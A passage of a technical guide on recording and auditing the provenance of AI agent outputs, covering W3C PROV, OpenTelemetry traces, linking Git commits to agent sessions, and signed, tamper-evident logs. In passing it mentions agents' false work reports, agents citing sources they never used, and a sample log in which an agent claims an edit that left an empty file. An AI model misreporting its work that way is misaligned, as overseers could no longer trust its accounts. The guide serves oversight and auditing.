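The same links also work forward. If someone discovers that the scan of a contract lacked its last page, they can find the tables and summaries that may need correcting by searching for every step that read the scan's digest, and then for every step that read those steps' outputs.

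A digest identifies content, so it can match more than one run. If Monday's and Thursday's tables are byte-for-byte identical, the search returns both records. This doesn't matter to someone judging the content, but if the manager has to know which run's copy she received, the pipeline also has to log each delivery.

### The W3C PROV model

Teams can write such records in a shared vocabulary. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the organization that maintains many of the web's technical standards, describes provenance with three basic types:

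- An *entity* is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects. `summary.docx` is an entity, and so is each contract.
- An *activity* occurs over a period of time and acts on or with entities, as the merge does.
- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. The term covers people, organizations and any running software, so it is broader than "AI agent".

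Named relations connect them. The contract run looks like this:

```
summary.docx        wasGeneratedBy     write-summary
write-summary       used               payment_terms.csv
payment_terms.csv   wasGeneratedBy     merge
merge               used               terms_a, terms_b, terms_c
terms_b.csv         wasGeneratedBy     read-b
read-b              used               contracts 081-160
read-b              wasAssociatedWith  subagent B
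subagent B          actedOnBehalfOf    lead agent
```

The relations point from a result to its source, so reading the first six lines in order follows the same steps as the lookup. The last line records delegation, in which the lead agent keeps some responsibility for the subagent's work.

When one of an entity's "fixed aspects" changes, the result is a new entity. In one of W3C's examples, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge can be two entities, with the drive between them as the activity. Likewise, the versions of `summary.docx` before and after a colleague fixes a typo are two entities. The standard calls the later one a *revision* of the earlier one.

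PROV also has a relation for derivation, `wasDerivedFrom`, which is harder to establish than use or generation. A derivation requires an activity to use the input and then generate the output, but that sequence doesn't prove a derivation. A painter may mix a paint and never apply it to the canvas, in which case the painting activity used the paint but the painting isn't derived from it. Similarly, subagent B opened the last page of contract 117 and wrote `terms_b.csv`, but the 30 in row 117 came from page 2. W3C doesn't specify how to establish that an input had an effect. Timing can rule out some derivations, because an entity can't affect an activity before the activity starts using it.

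### Prompts, model calls and tools

In the basic PROV model, `read-b` is a single activity, although it contains many model calls and tool calls. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, add more specific types for these:

| Type in PROV-AGENT | Basic PROV type | Example in the contract run |
|---|---|---|
| AIAgent | Agent | Subagent B |
| AgentTool | Activity | The tool call that opens contract 117 |
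| AIModelInvocation | Activity | The model call that requested it |
| Prompt | Entity | The text sent to the model |
| ResponseData | Entity | The model's reply |
| AIModel | Entity | The model's name, provider and settings, such as temperature |

A model invocation uses a prompt and a model to generate a response, which the record attributes to the agent. If a tool call depends on that response, a `wasInformedBy` relation links the tool call to the model invocation. Someone can then query the record to find which data led to a decision, which later outputs it affected, and where a wrong value first appeared.

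A developer adds this recording to a Python tool with one line above the function. The software then saves the inputs and outputs of every call to the tool. A wrapper around the language model saves each prompt, response and setting. Any model call that bypasses the wrapper would be missing from the record, so the harness should route every model call through it.

The researchers demonstrated the system on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for later layers, and an agent using GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice affects the next, so an error in one reply can spread through thousands of layers. The provenance graph lets an engineer trace a bad layer back to the reply and its prompt. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation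 was still under development. The first version stored only an identifier and a name for each agent. The data model can store tool versions, but the contract department would need to fill them in.

### Trace and span identifiers

Many companies already use OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for monitoring programs that run across several machines. A *span* is one timed operation, with its own identifier and usually the identifier of the parent span that started it. All the spans of one request share a trace identifier. If three subagents run on three servers and each passes these identifiers along, a monitoring tool can combine their spans into one record of the request.

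A run that spans several sessions may have several trace identifiers, so the run record should list them all. To save money, monitoring teams often keep only a sample of traces and delete them after a few weeks. That is fine for spotting slow requests, but for provenance the department has to keep every trace for as long as it keeps the resulting artifact.

OpenTelemetry also publishes naming conventions so that different tools can read the same data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describe a span for a model call and recommend naming it after the operation and the model. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extend these conventions to operations such as creating an agent.

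These conventions aren't final. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June, and the old page, OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now contains only a notice of the move. Wang (2026), writing on the blog of the software company TrueFoundry, notes that the new repository still marked them as "Development" and had no official release as of August 21. According to a November post by OpenTelemetry (2026), developers still have to map each framework's operations to the conventions and update the mapping when the framework changes. A team can use the conventions now, but it should store their version with each trace and keep the original data in case field names change.

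### What a timed log leaves out

Parent spans show which operation started another, and timestamps show when each one ran, but neither shows which data a step used. In the contract run, the three subagents work at the same time. If subagent B opens contract 117 at 09:14:02 and subagent C saves `terms_c.csv` a second later, the two events are next to each other in the log but unrelated. The merge may use both subagents' files twenty minutes and hundreds of log entries later.

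*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that infers such links from existing logs. The program collects identifiers, paths, file names and web addresses from each tool result, then links that result to any later tool call whose arguments contain one of them. It stores weaker matches, such as a value or column name that appears in both places, only as candidates. A language model can then propose changes to the graph, and the program rejects any that contradict the order of events. The program labels exact matches, candidates and the model's edits separately, so a reader can see which links are guesses.

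The researchers marked 234 links by hand in ten traces to test the program, but they haven't yet published accuracy figures. File names are also ambiguous when two runs, or two steps of one run, write different versions of `terms.csv`, because the name doesn't show which version a later step opened. A digest recorded when the later step opens the file identifies the version.

Some provenance formats have a similar weakness. The coding agent described by Aryan and Ekaputra, in *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, links every action to the one immediately before it, because timestamps alone can't distinguish steps that ran in parallel from steps that ran in sequence. Their sample record looks roughly like this in plain text:

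```
action 1   run baseline tests      tool: pytest   completed
action 2   blocked shell command   tool: shell    blocked
           reason: policy: no network commands
           wasInformedBy: action 1
```

This establishes the order and preserves the reason for the refusal, which a log of only successful calls would omit. But in PROV, `wasInformedBy` means that one activity used something the other generated, and nothing in the sample shows that the shell command used the test results. An auditor who takes the link literally would infer a dependence that may not exist.

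Aryan and Ekaputra also estimate what an edit affected by searching for other actions that used the same file. Their searches took a median of 13 to 31 milliseconds on small graphs from one simple bug-fixing task. A shared file narrows down which actions to check but doesn't prove that the edit affected them.

### Influence and support

Even a complete record of which step used which input doesn't show whether the input justifies the result. In their survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues separate a source that *influenced* a conclusion from one that *supports* it. A source influenced the conclusion if the conclusion would have been different without it. It supports the conclusion if its content gives good reason to accept it. The contract run has examples of each without the other:

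| Row in the table | Source | Influenced the row? | Supports the row? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117: 30 days (wrong) | Page 2 of contract 117 | Yes, the subagent copied it | No, the clause is no longer in force |
| 117: 30 days (wrong) | Amendment on the last page | Apparently not | No, it sets 60 days |
| 230: 30 days (guessed, right) | The 50 contracts read earlier | Yes, they prompted the guess | No, they are other contracts |
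| 230: 30 days (guessed, right) | Contract 230, never opened | No | Yes |

To check whether a source supports a conclusion, a person or a model compares the two, as in the checks of research reports described earlier. To check whether the source influenced the conclusion, someone removes or changes the source, reruns the step and sees whether the result changes. This takes at least one rerun for every possible link. Agents require more reruns because their results vary even when the source stays the same, so a single changed result is weak evidence of influence.

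Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend recording how each link was established. The harness can log that the merge used `terms_b.csv`, and anyone can check the log to confirm it. The influence of page 2 on row 117 can only be inferred, from reruns or someone's judgment. If the agent cites page 2, the link is only declared. This is the weakest basis, because a model can cite a page it never used. More detailed logging doesn't turn a declared or inferred link into a logged one. For an auditable agent, the survey recommends logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun steps and on people who label support consistently.

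The survey covers 71 works and reports three gaps:

- Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as checking claims, finding the cause of a failure, blocking unsafe tool calls and repairing the damage. Most do one or two of these well.
- None of the 25 benchmark entries in its catalog tests the whole chain, from evidence and tool results through memory and intermediate claims to the final answer, outside effects and recovery.
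- The published descriptions of these systems rarely mention any protection against later changes to the trace. Whoever runs the agent could edit or shorten the record. (Signatures, covered in the section on signing the record, address this.)

The researchers found the works by following citations from 15 starting points, and no independent second reader checked their ratings. They could have missed a system that fills one of these gaps. The first gap is the least certain, because their comparison table lists only each system's main use.

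There is also no agreed measure of how complete a trace is, because whatever is missing was never recorded. The survey suggests testing a recorder on runs that have a second, complete log. For the contract pipeline, the file server's log of opened files could serve as the comparison.

### When the lookup fails

**A person edits the file.** After the colleague fixes the typo, the digest of `summary.docx` matches no record. The failed search shows only that the bytes differ, not whether someone corrected a comma or changed a payment term. If people edit files through the pipeline, it can save the new version as a revision, with the colleague as the responsible agent and the old digest as its source. To help trace edits made elsewhere, the harness can write the run identifier into the document's properties before computing the original digest. The identifier usually survives an edit, so the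 manager can find the likely run and compare her copy with the stored original. Anyone can copy an identifier into another file, though, so it doesn't prove which run produced the file. The harness can't put the digest itself inside the file, because adding it would change the bytes.

**Converting a file to another format changes its bytes.** A PDF of the summary has a different digest from the Word file even if every word is the same. Saving the Word file again can also change its digest. The pipeline should do the conversion itself and record it as another step, with the converter's version and the digests before and after. For tables, it can also store a second digest of a standardized form, with fixed line endings and sorted rows, so that harmless differences don't break the match. That form should not treat 001 and 1 as the same value. Spreadsheet programs often turn file number 001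 into 1 when someone opens and saves a table, and a pipeline that finds contracts by their three-digit names may then fail to find file 1.

**Two runs write to the same path.** If Thursday's run replaces Monday's `summary.docx`, a record that stores only the path will point from Monday's run to Thursday's file. A record with digests can still identify a copy of either file, but Monday's original is gone unless someone saved it. Giving each run its own folder, named after the run identifier, avoids this. It also prevents the harness from recording the wrong digest because another run overwrote a file before the harness read it back.

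Subagents' transcripts may be stored on other machines with shorter retention periods, so the run record should give the location and digest of every transcript. When the run ends, the harness can compare the number of subagents started with the number of transcripts saved, and mark the run as incomplete if one is missing. If this check is done a month later, the missing transcript may already have been deleted.

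The harness itself can write the file or answer, even when the digest matches, the path is right and every transcript is present. If the record names only the run, readers would attribute the output to the agent.

### Answers that came from the harness

The best-documented examples are the Magentic-One runs described at the start. In these runs, a content filter rejected a routine call in which the lead agent asked a model to update its record of progress. The resulting error stopped the lead agent, and the experiment script supplied the final answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues saw this repeatedly while annotating the runs.

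The researchers searched the text of all 184 runs in the Who&When collection for this ending, so the count doesn't depend on the AI annotator they used elsewhere in the study. The error ended 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%), and in 25 of these the script supplied an answer. None of the other system's 126 runs ended this way.

Who&When tests methods for identifying which agent caused a failure. Its labels for the 25 runs rarely name the lead agent as the cause and often name the web-browsing agent, which may well have made a real mistake earlier in some of those runs. But the script produced the answer that was marked wrong, and a method that learns to pick the web-browsing agent would get credit for matching the label.

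If a script's answer happened to be right, the agent would be credited with a success even though it never gave an answer. The collection contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often this happens.

After they noticed the problem, Wang, Wen and colleagues added two questions to their annotation form, asking whether a provider error ended the run and whether the harness gave a final answer that no agent had produced. A harness can answer both automatically. In the sample record above, the line "ended by: final message from lead agent" answers them for Monday's run. If a provider error had ended that run, the harness should have recorded the error and either delivered no summary or labeled any file it wrote as written by the harness.

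### Linking a benchmark score to its run

A benchmark score is an artifact too, and people choose models because of it. Someone who doubts a score needs to get from the number to the attempt behind it:

| The score must link to | What can go wrong without the link |
|---|---|
| The attempt: run identifier, task version and attempt number | Nobody can tell whether the agent passed on its first try or on the best of five |
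| The graded state: a digest of the files, database or answer that the grader examined | The files may have changed between the agent's last step and the grading |
| The grader: its version and full output | After someone fixes a faulty test, nobody knows which scores to recompute |
| The transcripts: a digest for each agent's transcript | An auditor may read a different attempt from the one that got the score |
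| The ending: a final message, a time limit or a provider error | An answer from the harness counts as the agent's |

The graded state and the transcripts have to come from the same attempt. Suppose an agent fails a task twice and passes on the third try, but the results folder keeps the first transcript and the last score. An auditor would see the agent give up on a task it was scored as passing, and might wrongly suspect the grader. If the grading output and the transcript both include the run identifier, a program can catch the mismatch before anyone publishes the score.

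Recording how each run ended also makes it possible to report harness-terminated runs separately, as Wang, Wen and colleagues recommend. Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks, solves 60, fails 25 and loses the other 15 to provider errors. It solved 60% of all tasks and 71% of the 85 that weren't lost. The 60% figure is closer to what a customer with the same provider would experience, but 71% is a better measure of the agents' ability if the 15 lost tasks weren't unusually hard. A reader given only the 60% score can't calculate the other figure or check whether the lost tasks were harder.

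## Linking code commits to agent sessions

The contract pipeline's own code is an artifact too. Suppose a coding agent wrote `rows.py`, the program that checks the table's file numbers. A developer who finds a strange line in it may want to read the conversation that produced it. Code is easier to trace than a Word file in that teams usually keep it in a version control system such as Git, which gives every saved change an identifier.

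A *commit* is a saved change in Git. Each commit has a 40-character hexadecimal identifier, which Git computes from the files, the message, the author, the dates and the previous commit's identifier. Changing one word of the message therefore changes the identifier. `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line of a file, but Git doesn't record which agent session, if any, led to that commit.

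One commit can include work from several sessions, and one session can contribute to several commits. Suppose a developer plans a new rule for `rows.py` with an agent on Monday, has an agent write it in a new session on Tuesday, and then commits it. Later in Tuesday's session, the agent fixes a bug in `recount.py`, and the developer commits that fix separately. A complete record would link the `rows.py` commit to both sessions and Tuesday's session to both commits.

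### Three places to keep the link

The code-hosting service GitHub runs its Copilot coding agent on its own servers. Since March 2026, each of the agent's commit messages has ended with a *trailer* (a labeled line) called `Agent-Logs-Url`, which links to the session logs (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*). The commit names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author.

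Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format from the maker of the Cursor code editor, uses separate records to map ranges of lines to conversations. Each record can hold the conversation's web address, while the conversation itself stays with the agent's vendor. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), an announcement by one of several companies that support the draft, says that leaving the conversation with the vendor helps keep personal data out of the records.

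The open-source tool Entire saves the whole transcript of an agent session. When a developer or agent makes a commit, the tool stores the session as a *checkpoint* on a separate branch of the repository and adds a trailer with the checkpoint's identifier to the commit message, according to Entire's *Checkpoints*.

| | GitHub session link | Agent Trace | Entire checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the commit message | Address of the session log | Nothing | Checkpoint identifier |
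| Where the transcript is | GitHub's servers | The agent vendor's servers | The code repository, or a separate one |
| Smallest unit linked | A commit | A range of lines | A commit |
| Agents covered | Copilot's cloud agent | Any agent whose tool writes the records | Several, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI |

### From a line of code to a conversation

The Agent Trace draft includes a sample record. In plain text, its main part looks like this:

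```
revision        a1b2c3d4 (git)
file            src/utils/parser.ts
  lines         42-67
  hash          murmur3:9f2e8a1b
  contributor   ai, claude-opus-4-5-20251101
  conversation  12345
```

Suppose a developer wants to know where line 70 of `parser.ts` came from, and a colleague has since added 20 lines of comments at the top of the file. The lookup has three steps:

1. Run `git blame` on line 70. It names commit a1b2c3d4 and can also show that the line was number 50 in that commit.
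2. Find the trace record for that commit and file.
3. Find the range that contains line 50. It is 42–67, so the line came from conversation 12345.

The draft uses the same letter for the line number in the first and last steps, but its ranges refer to positions in the recorded commit. A tool that followed these steps literally would look for line 70 in the last step and find nothing.

The commit identifier and the conversation's address are both optional, so a valid record may also fail to link a commit to a conversation. The draft is at an early stage. Its sample records give the version as "0.1.0", but its schema accepts only two numbers, as in "1.0", so a strict validator would reject the samples.

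If an agent writes a script that generates code, the draft still attributes the code to the agent. It leaves the method of attribution to whoever implements the format, but suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs.

### When commits and code change

Developers often rewrite their history. A *rebase* replays commits on top of a different starting point, which gives them new identifiers. A *squash merge* replaces all the commits on a branch with a single new one. Code also moves, and people and programs edit it. The three methods respond differently:

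| Event | GitHub session link | Agent Trace | Entire checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebase | Survives if the message does | The recorded Git identifier no longer matches | Survives if the message does |
| Squash merge | Survives if the new message includes the trailer | The recorded Git identifier no longer matches | Survives if the new message includes the trailer |
| Code moves to another file | The line leads to the commit that moved it | The hash can find the text if the whole range moved unchanged | The line leads to the commit that moved it |
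| A formatting tool changes the code | Changed lines lead to the formatting commit | The hash no longer matches | Changed lines lead to the formatting commit |
| A person edits the code later | Edited lines lead to the person's commit | Edited lines lead to the person's commit, and the range's hash no longer matches | Edited lines lead to the person's commit |
| The session link expires or is private | The reader has only the commit | The line range remains, with the model's name if recorded | The transcript remains available to anyone who can read the repository that holds it |

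A rebase gives commits new identifiers, so the second step of the Agent Trace lookup finds no matching record. Jujutsu, another version control system, avoids this with a change identifier that stays the same through a rebase. For Git, the draft leaves the handling of rebases and merge commits to implementers, who are expected to try different solutions. One option is to store the output of `git patch-id`, a fingerprint of the change, which normally stays the same after a rebase without conflicts.

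A trailer is sturdier because it is part of the commit message. In *The Entire CLI*, Scarlett (2026) writes that Entire's link can survive rebasing, amending, squashing and copying a commit to another branch. But the link breaks if the trailer is removed from the message. In *Rewording commits can silently break Entire linkage when Entire-Checkpoint trailers are dropped*, SvenMeyer describes rewording three commits and losing all three session links, while two neighboring commits kept theirs. A contributor, peyton-alt (2026), proposed a script that updates Entire's local records after an amend or rebase, but it doesn't cover bulk rewriting tools or changes made on the hosting service.

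The hosting service GitLab drops trailers from squash merges by default, so Entire tells teams in its documentation to change the message template to include the original commit messages. The new commit may then link to several sessions, and its message doesn't show which session wrote which lines. A team can use a program to compare the trailers before and after each merge and report any that are missing.

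`git blame` can search for lines moved from other files, and it can skip formatting commits that a team lists. Both options help with all three methods.

Agent Trace's optional hash is meant to help tools track code that moves between files. It works only if the range moves as a block and its text stays the same. The draft doesn't specify which bytes to hash, so two tools could treat line endings differently and produce different hashes for the same code. Running the formatter before recording the trace avoids a common mismatch, in which formatting changes the text after it has been hashed.

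The hash in the sample record doesn't protect against deliberate changes. Murmur3 is designed for fast lookups, and the value shown has only eight hexadecimal digits, or about 4.3 billion possibilities, so someone can easily construct different code with the same hash. Among about 77,000 different ranges, there is also a 50% chance that two share a hash by accident, so a tool should compare the text after finding a match. A stronger hash wouldn't be enough without a signature, because anyone who can edit the record can also replace the hash.

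If a person edits an agent's code and commits everything together, linking the commit to a session doesn't show which of them wrote each line. Entire's experimental command `entire blame` marks a line as AI if its commit came from an agent session, even if a person rewrote the line before committing. Entire's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that keeping each line's attribution correct would require repairing it wherever history changes, because lines shift, split and merge.

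Agent Trace links individual lines, which gives finer detail, but it leaves others to repair those links after a rebase. For an audit, a lasting link to the commit is usually more useful than a link to a line that breaks at the next rebase, because an auditor who has the whole transcript can look for the edit that produced the line.

### Links that lead nowhere

GitHub describes its session link as permanent. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, users can archive Copilot's cloud sessions but not delete them, and anyone with access to the repository can read them. An outside auditor would need that access to read them. Sessions on a developer's own machine are private by default, and the developer can delete them.

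The link also depends on GitHub continuing to store the logs. Enterprise customers with managed accounts can keep their own copies by exporting prompts, responses and tool calls (GitHub, *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*, 2026). For Agent Trace, the vendor decides how long a conversation stays online. A team that relies on either kind of link should archive the transcript and store its digest, as with the other transcripts in the run record.

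Entire doesn't depend on a vendor's server, but its transcripts can reveal too much, and anyone can read them if the repository is public. Entire tries to remove passwords and keys but doesn't guarantee that it finds them all. A team can put the checkpoints in a separate private repository, but if that repository is unreachable, Entire prints a warning and uploads the code anyway. The commit may then point to a transcript that exists only on one developer's laptop.

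Some commits aren't linked to a session. The session may have started before anyone installed Entire, or the developer may have declined to link it. Someone can attach a session by hand later, but the link then depends on their judgment about which session belongs to the commit.

### What linked sessions show about agent code

Researchers can use these links to find out what happens to code after an agent writes it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions, with over 54,000 checkpoints and 2 million tool calls, from more than 700 public repositories whose developers used Entire. Yang and colleagues took the false work reports they studied from this collection.

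Commits included 59.4% of the code that agents produced. Users left out about 30% and overwrote about 3%, and agents replaced about 8% of it themselves. The calculation excludes the roughly one quarter of sessions in which people wrote all the committed code, so the share of agent code committed across all sessions may be lower.

In 41% of sessions, agents wrote more than 99% of the committed lines. In those sessions, 65.0% of the agent's code reached a commit, compared with 55.9% in sessions where people and agents both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the agents may have written more suitable code when they wrote nearly all of it, or that users may have checked it less carefully.

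Committed code isn't necessarily correct, and it may not last. A line counts even if someone deletes it the next day. The researchers also used a program to scan each commit for security flaws. It found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 added lines where agents wrote nearly everything, and 0.12 where people wrote all the code. The program can raise false alarms, and people may give agents different kinds of work than they do themselves, so the gap doesn't show that agents would write less secure code for the same task.

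The developers all chose to install Entire and publish their sessions, which makes them early adopters. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Developers who keep their conversations private may use agents differently, and companies with strict code review may discard a different share of the code.

### Deciding which sessions contributed

An Entire checkpoint lists every session that was open in the workspace when the developer made the commit, even one in another window where she asked an unrelated question. Someone still has to work out which sessions contributed to the commit.

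Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, had to do this before they could turn SWE-chat sessions into test tasks. Their program worked in four steps:

1. It grouped neighboring commits on a branch if they were at most 24 hours apart and listed a common session.
2. A language model read each session alongside the code changes. It confirmed a session only if it could cite an instruction, a proposal or an edit in the transcript that led to those changes.
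3. The program regrouped the commits, using only the confirmed sessions.
4. A model divided each group into pieces of work with one goal each.

Repeated model calls had to agree on which sessions contributed and on where a piece of work began and ended. The program also kept the full transcript of every confirmed session, because developers often state requirements before their first commit.

About 14% of the resulting tasks drew on several sessions, and 87.6% depended on requirements that the developer added or changed after the opening message. An auditor who reads only the latest session, or only its first prompt, would often miss the reason for a change. The tasks had passed several filters, including a minimum of 100 changed lines, so these percentages may be different for small everyday commits.

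Lu and colleagues also applied the method to a company's private records. The original developers endorsed over 94% of the reconstructed pieces of work, task descriptions and quality criteria they reviewed. This is good evidence that the method works at that company, but it doesn't measure how accurate the links are in the public data.

If the harness makes the commit, a pipeline can avoid much of the guesswork about which sessions produced it. The harness can compare each edit in the traces with the committed change and list only the sessions whose edits appear there. It should list planning sessions separately, since they may have shaped the code without editing a file.

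### Labels in commit messages

Some projects only ask contributors to disclose that they used a model. A one-line label such as `Assisted-by: LLM` does this, but it doesn't link the commit to a session.

The Linux kernel project recently dropped its requirement that commit labels include the agent's name and the model's version. In *coding-assistants*, Corbet (2026) posted a July 2026 patch by Christian Brauner that shortened the label to `Assisted-by: LLM`. Brauner argued that model names gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet also noted that at least one maintainer was removing the labels before accepting patches.

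Kernel developers disagreed about whether to keep the label. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wrote in the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* that he wanted it so he could review labeled patches accordingly. In the *coding-assistants* discussion, another developer replied that nobody can enforce disclosure, because contributors can deny using a model and reviewers can't prove otherwise, and that honest contributors then face more suspicion than those who stay silent. Someone else answered that maintainers would also lose trust in contributors they believed were hiding their use of a model.

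By October, the Linux kernel project had decided to drop its AI tag requirement, as Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but they suggested putting this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, according to an article quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). LPAR objects that if serious defects appear later, it will be hard to tell whether a model wrote the code. The information may still be in the mailing-list archive, but someone searching only the commits won't find it.

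The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* still forbids agents from adding a `Signed-off-by` line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. Only a person can legally certify this, and that person must also review the code and take full responsibility for it.

Even a label that a tool adds automatically can be false. In 2026, Microsoft's code editor VS Code began adding `Co-authored-by: Copilot` to commits by default. The editor's release history, quoted in Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance*, attributes the errors to a bug that credited Copilot with code completions that weren't its own. The label appeared even when users had turned off the editor's AI features. Dmitriy Vasyura, the Microsoft engineer who promised a fix, wrote that "it should not be reporting changes that were not done by AI", quoted in TechRadar's *That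 is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*. Microsoft then made the label optional.

A harness can prevent this kind of error by adding a label only when the trace contains an edit that is also in the commit. It can then put the run identifier in the same trailer so a reader can check the label against the trace.

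## Signing the record and auditing an artifact

Tracing `summary.docx` to Monday's run relies on a record that anyone with write access can change. Someone could assign the file to a different run, or add 30 contracts to the list of files a subagent opened, and then replace the digests to match. A *tamper-evident* log lets an auditor detect such edits, though it doesn't prevent them.

### Hash chains

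Each entry in a hash chain contains the hash of the entry before it. Three entries from the contract run might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
entry 41   subagent B read contract 116   previous 5c20   hash 6b1e
entry 42   subagent B read contract 117   previous 6b1e   hash d04a
entry 43   subagent B read contract 118   previous d04a   hash 92f7
```

If someone later changes entry 42, its hash changes, but entry 43 still contains the old hash, d04a. A program that recomputes the hashes finds the mismatch. To hide the edit, the person has to recompute entry 43 and every entry after it, which takes a program only moments. The department therefore has to keep the latest hash somewhere that person can't reach.

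Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a log with three layers. The first is a hash chain. The second takes each batch of 100 entries and combines their hashes in pairs until a single hash, the *root*, remains. It then hashes each root together with the previous one. The third layer publishes the results on a public blockchain, where the log's owner can't change them. The researchers tampered with ten positions in a synthetic log of 10,000 entries:

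| Tampering | Detected by the chain alone | With batches | With batches and published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed only changes to the last entry, because no later entry exists to reveal them. A *fork* is a second, internally consistent version of the log, so only a comparison with an outside copy reveals it. The last row also applies to an attacker who edits an entry and recomputes all the later hashes, because that produces a consistent log too.

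The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry. Publishing 1,000 roots for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 at the fees the researchers assumed. They recommend a public blockchain only for parties who haven't agreed on anyone to trust, and consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. In the contract pipeline, the harness could send the latest hash to the company's internal audit office when each run ends.

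An outside copy protects only the entries that existed when someone made it. An attacker who controls the machine can then fill the log with false entries that have valid hashes.

### Signatures and in-toto statements

A hash chain doesn't show who wrote the log. A digital signature ties a record to the holder of a secret key:

1. The signing program computes the record's digest.
2. It uses the secret key to compute a signature from that digest.
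3. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the record. If a single byte of the record changes, the check fails.

The software industry already has a common format for what to sign. It comes from in-toto, a framework for securing the steps that produce software. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a type that identifies the format, a *subject* that lists artifacts by digest, a *predicate type* that names the kind of content, and a *predicate* that holds the content. For the report on the 240 contracts, it could look like this:

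```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "summary.docx", "digest": { "sha256": "f61a" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "example:agent-run:v1",
  "predicate": {
    "run": "7c41e09b",
    "runRecord": "b7d3",
    "producedBy": "write-summary",
    "contractsOpened": 240,
    "transcripts": {
      "lead": "40cd", "A": "2e95", "B": "7a1e", "C": "e16f"
    },
    "endedBy": "final message from lead agent"
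  }
}
```

A real statement contains the full digests and gives the type as the address of the format's definition. A wrapper called DSSE holds the statement and its signature. Matching uses only the digest, so renaming the file doesn't affect it.

The format does not specify what a predicate must contain or who must sign it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, sets such requirements in levels. Its *Build* track covers how a platform turns inputs into a package, and its *Source* track covers how a change enters a code repository.

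| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The platform records how it built the package | The team uses version control |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs that record | The repository's platform preserves the history and issues a record of each revision |
| 3 | The platform isolates runs from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | The platform continuously enforces the organization's own rules, such as required tests |
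| 4 | Not defined | Two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches |

A level 1 build record is easy to forge. Forging one at level 2 takes a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one, and forging one at level 3 means exploiting a vulnerability that is beyond most attackers' abilities. The levels don't rate the quality of the code or protect against a malicious producer.

SLSA also applies to artifacts other than software. In the contract run, the agent's tool calls take the place of the build steps, so level 3 would require a signing key that no tool call can reach. The source track is harder to apply to agents. It lets an organization exempt a "trusted robot" from the two-person review if no single person can alter the robot's identity or code. The definition doesn't cover the robot's instructions, though. A coding agent's code can stay fixed while a prompt or a web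 page changes what the agent does, so a team shouldn't grant this exemption to an agent by default.

### Linking signed evidence to agent sessions

in-toto and SLSA grew up around software builds, which normally follow a fixed script. *Proof of Execution* (2026) contrasts these builds with agent runs, which act on live systems and can take a different path each time. The TODO Group, a network for corporate open-source offices, lists what the existing formats may not capture, including which model took part, which instructions guided it and how closely a person reviewed the result.

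Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, identify a more specific gap. An in-toto statement can express that a named step produced a named artifact, but the existing formats have no standard way to express that certain agent sessions affected a certain commit. Their proposal, from the software company JFrog, adds this in four steps:

1. A program attached to the harness saves a log of each session, with the prompts, tool calls, results and replies.
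2. When someone makes the commit, the program signs an in-toto statement whose subject is that commit. The statement lists the location and SHA-256 digest of every session log, and names an accountable owner.
3. A registry stores the statement and the logs.
4. Before a merge or release, a *gate* fetches the statement, checks the signature and all the digests, and compares the fields with the company's rules. If the statement is missing, the gate blocks the change.

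A separate evaluator can also read the logs and sign a second statement about whether the agent followed written policies. GitHub counts a skipped check as a pass, so in the fourth step a missing statement has to make the check fail.

Kainan and Hershman recommend issuing the statement only after a commit reaches the main branch, which avoids many of the broken links described in the previous section. But they define the relevant sessions as those that edited the committed code, so the statement could omit planning sessions.

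They haven't reported any test of the system in operation. Their examples are illustrations, and one unintentionally shows the limits of signing. In the sample log, the agent replies that it added a rate limiter to a file, but the digest recorded for that file after the write is the SHA-256 digest of an empty file. This is surely a placeholder, but a signature over the log would still be valid if an agent had really written nothing.

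### Binding a claim to its source and its run

A statement about a whole commit or report doesn't show where each sentence came from. A report can also contain a genuine quotation and a genuine trace that don't belong together. Suppose the claim "contract 118 sets a term of 30 days" is accompanied by a quotation from contract 116 and a link to Monday's trace. A program that checks them separately will pass both, because the quotation is in contract 116 and the trace is intact.

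Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, bind these parts together in a *receipt* for each claim. It contains:

- the claim and its exact position in the recorded answer
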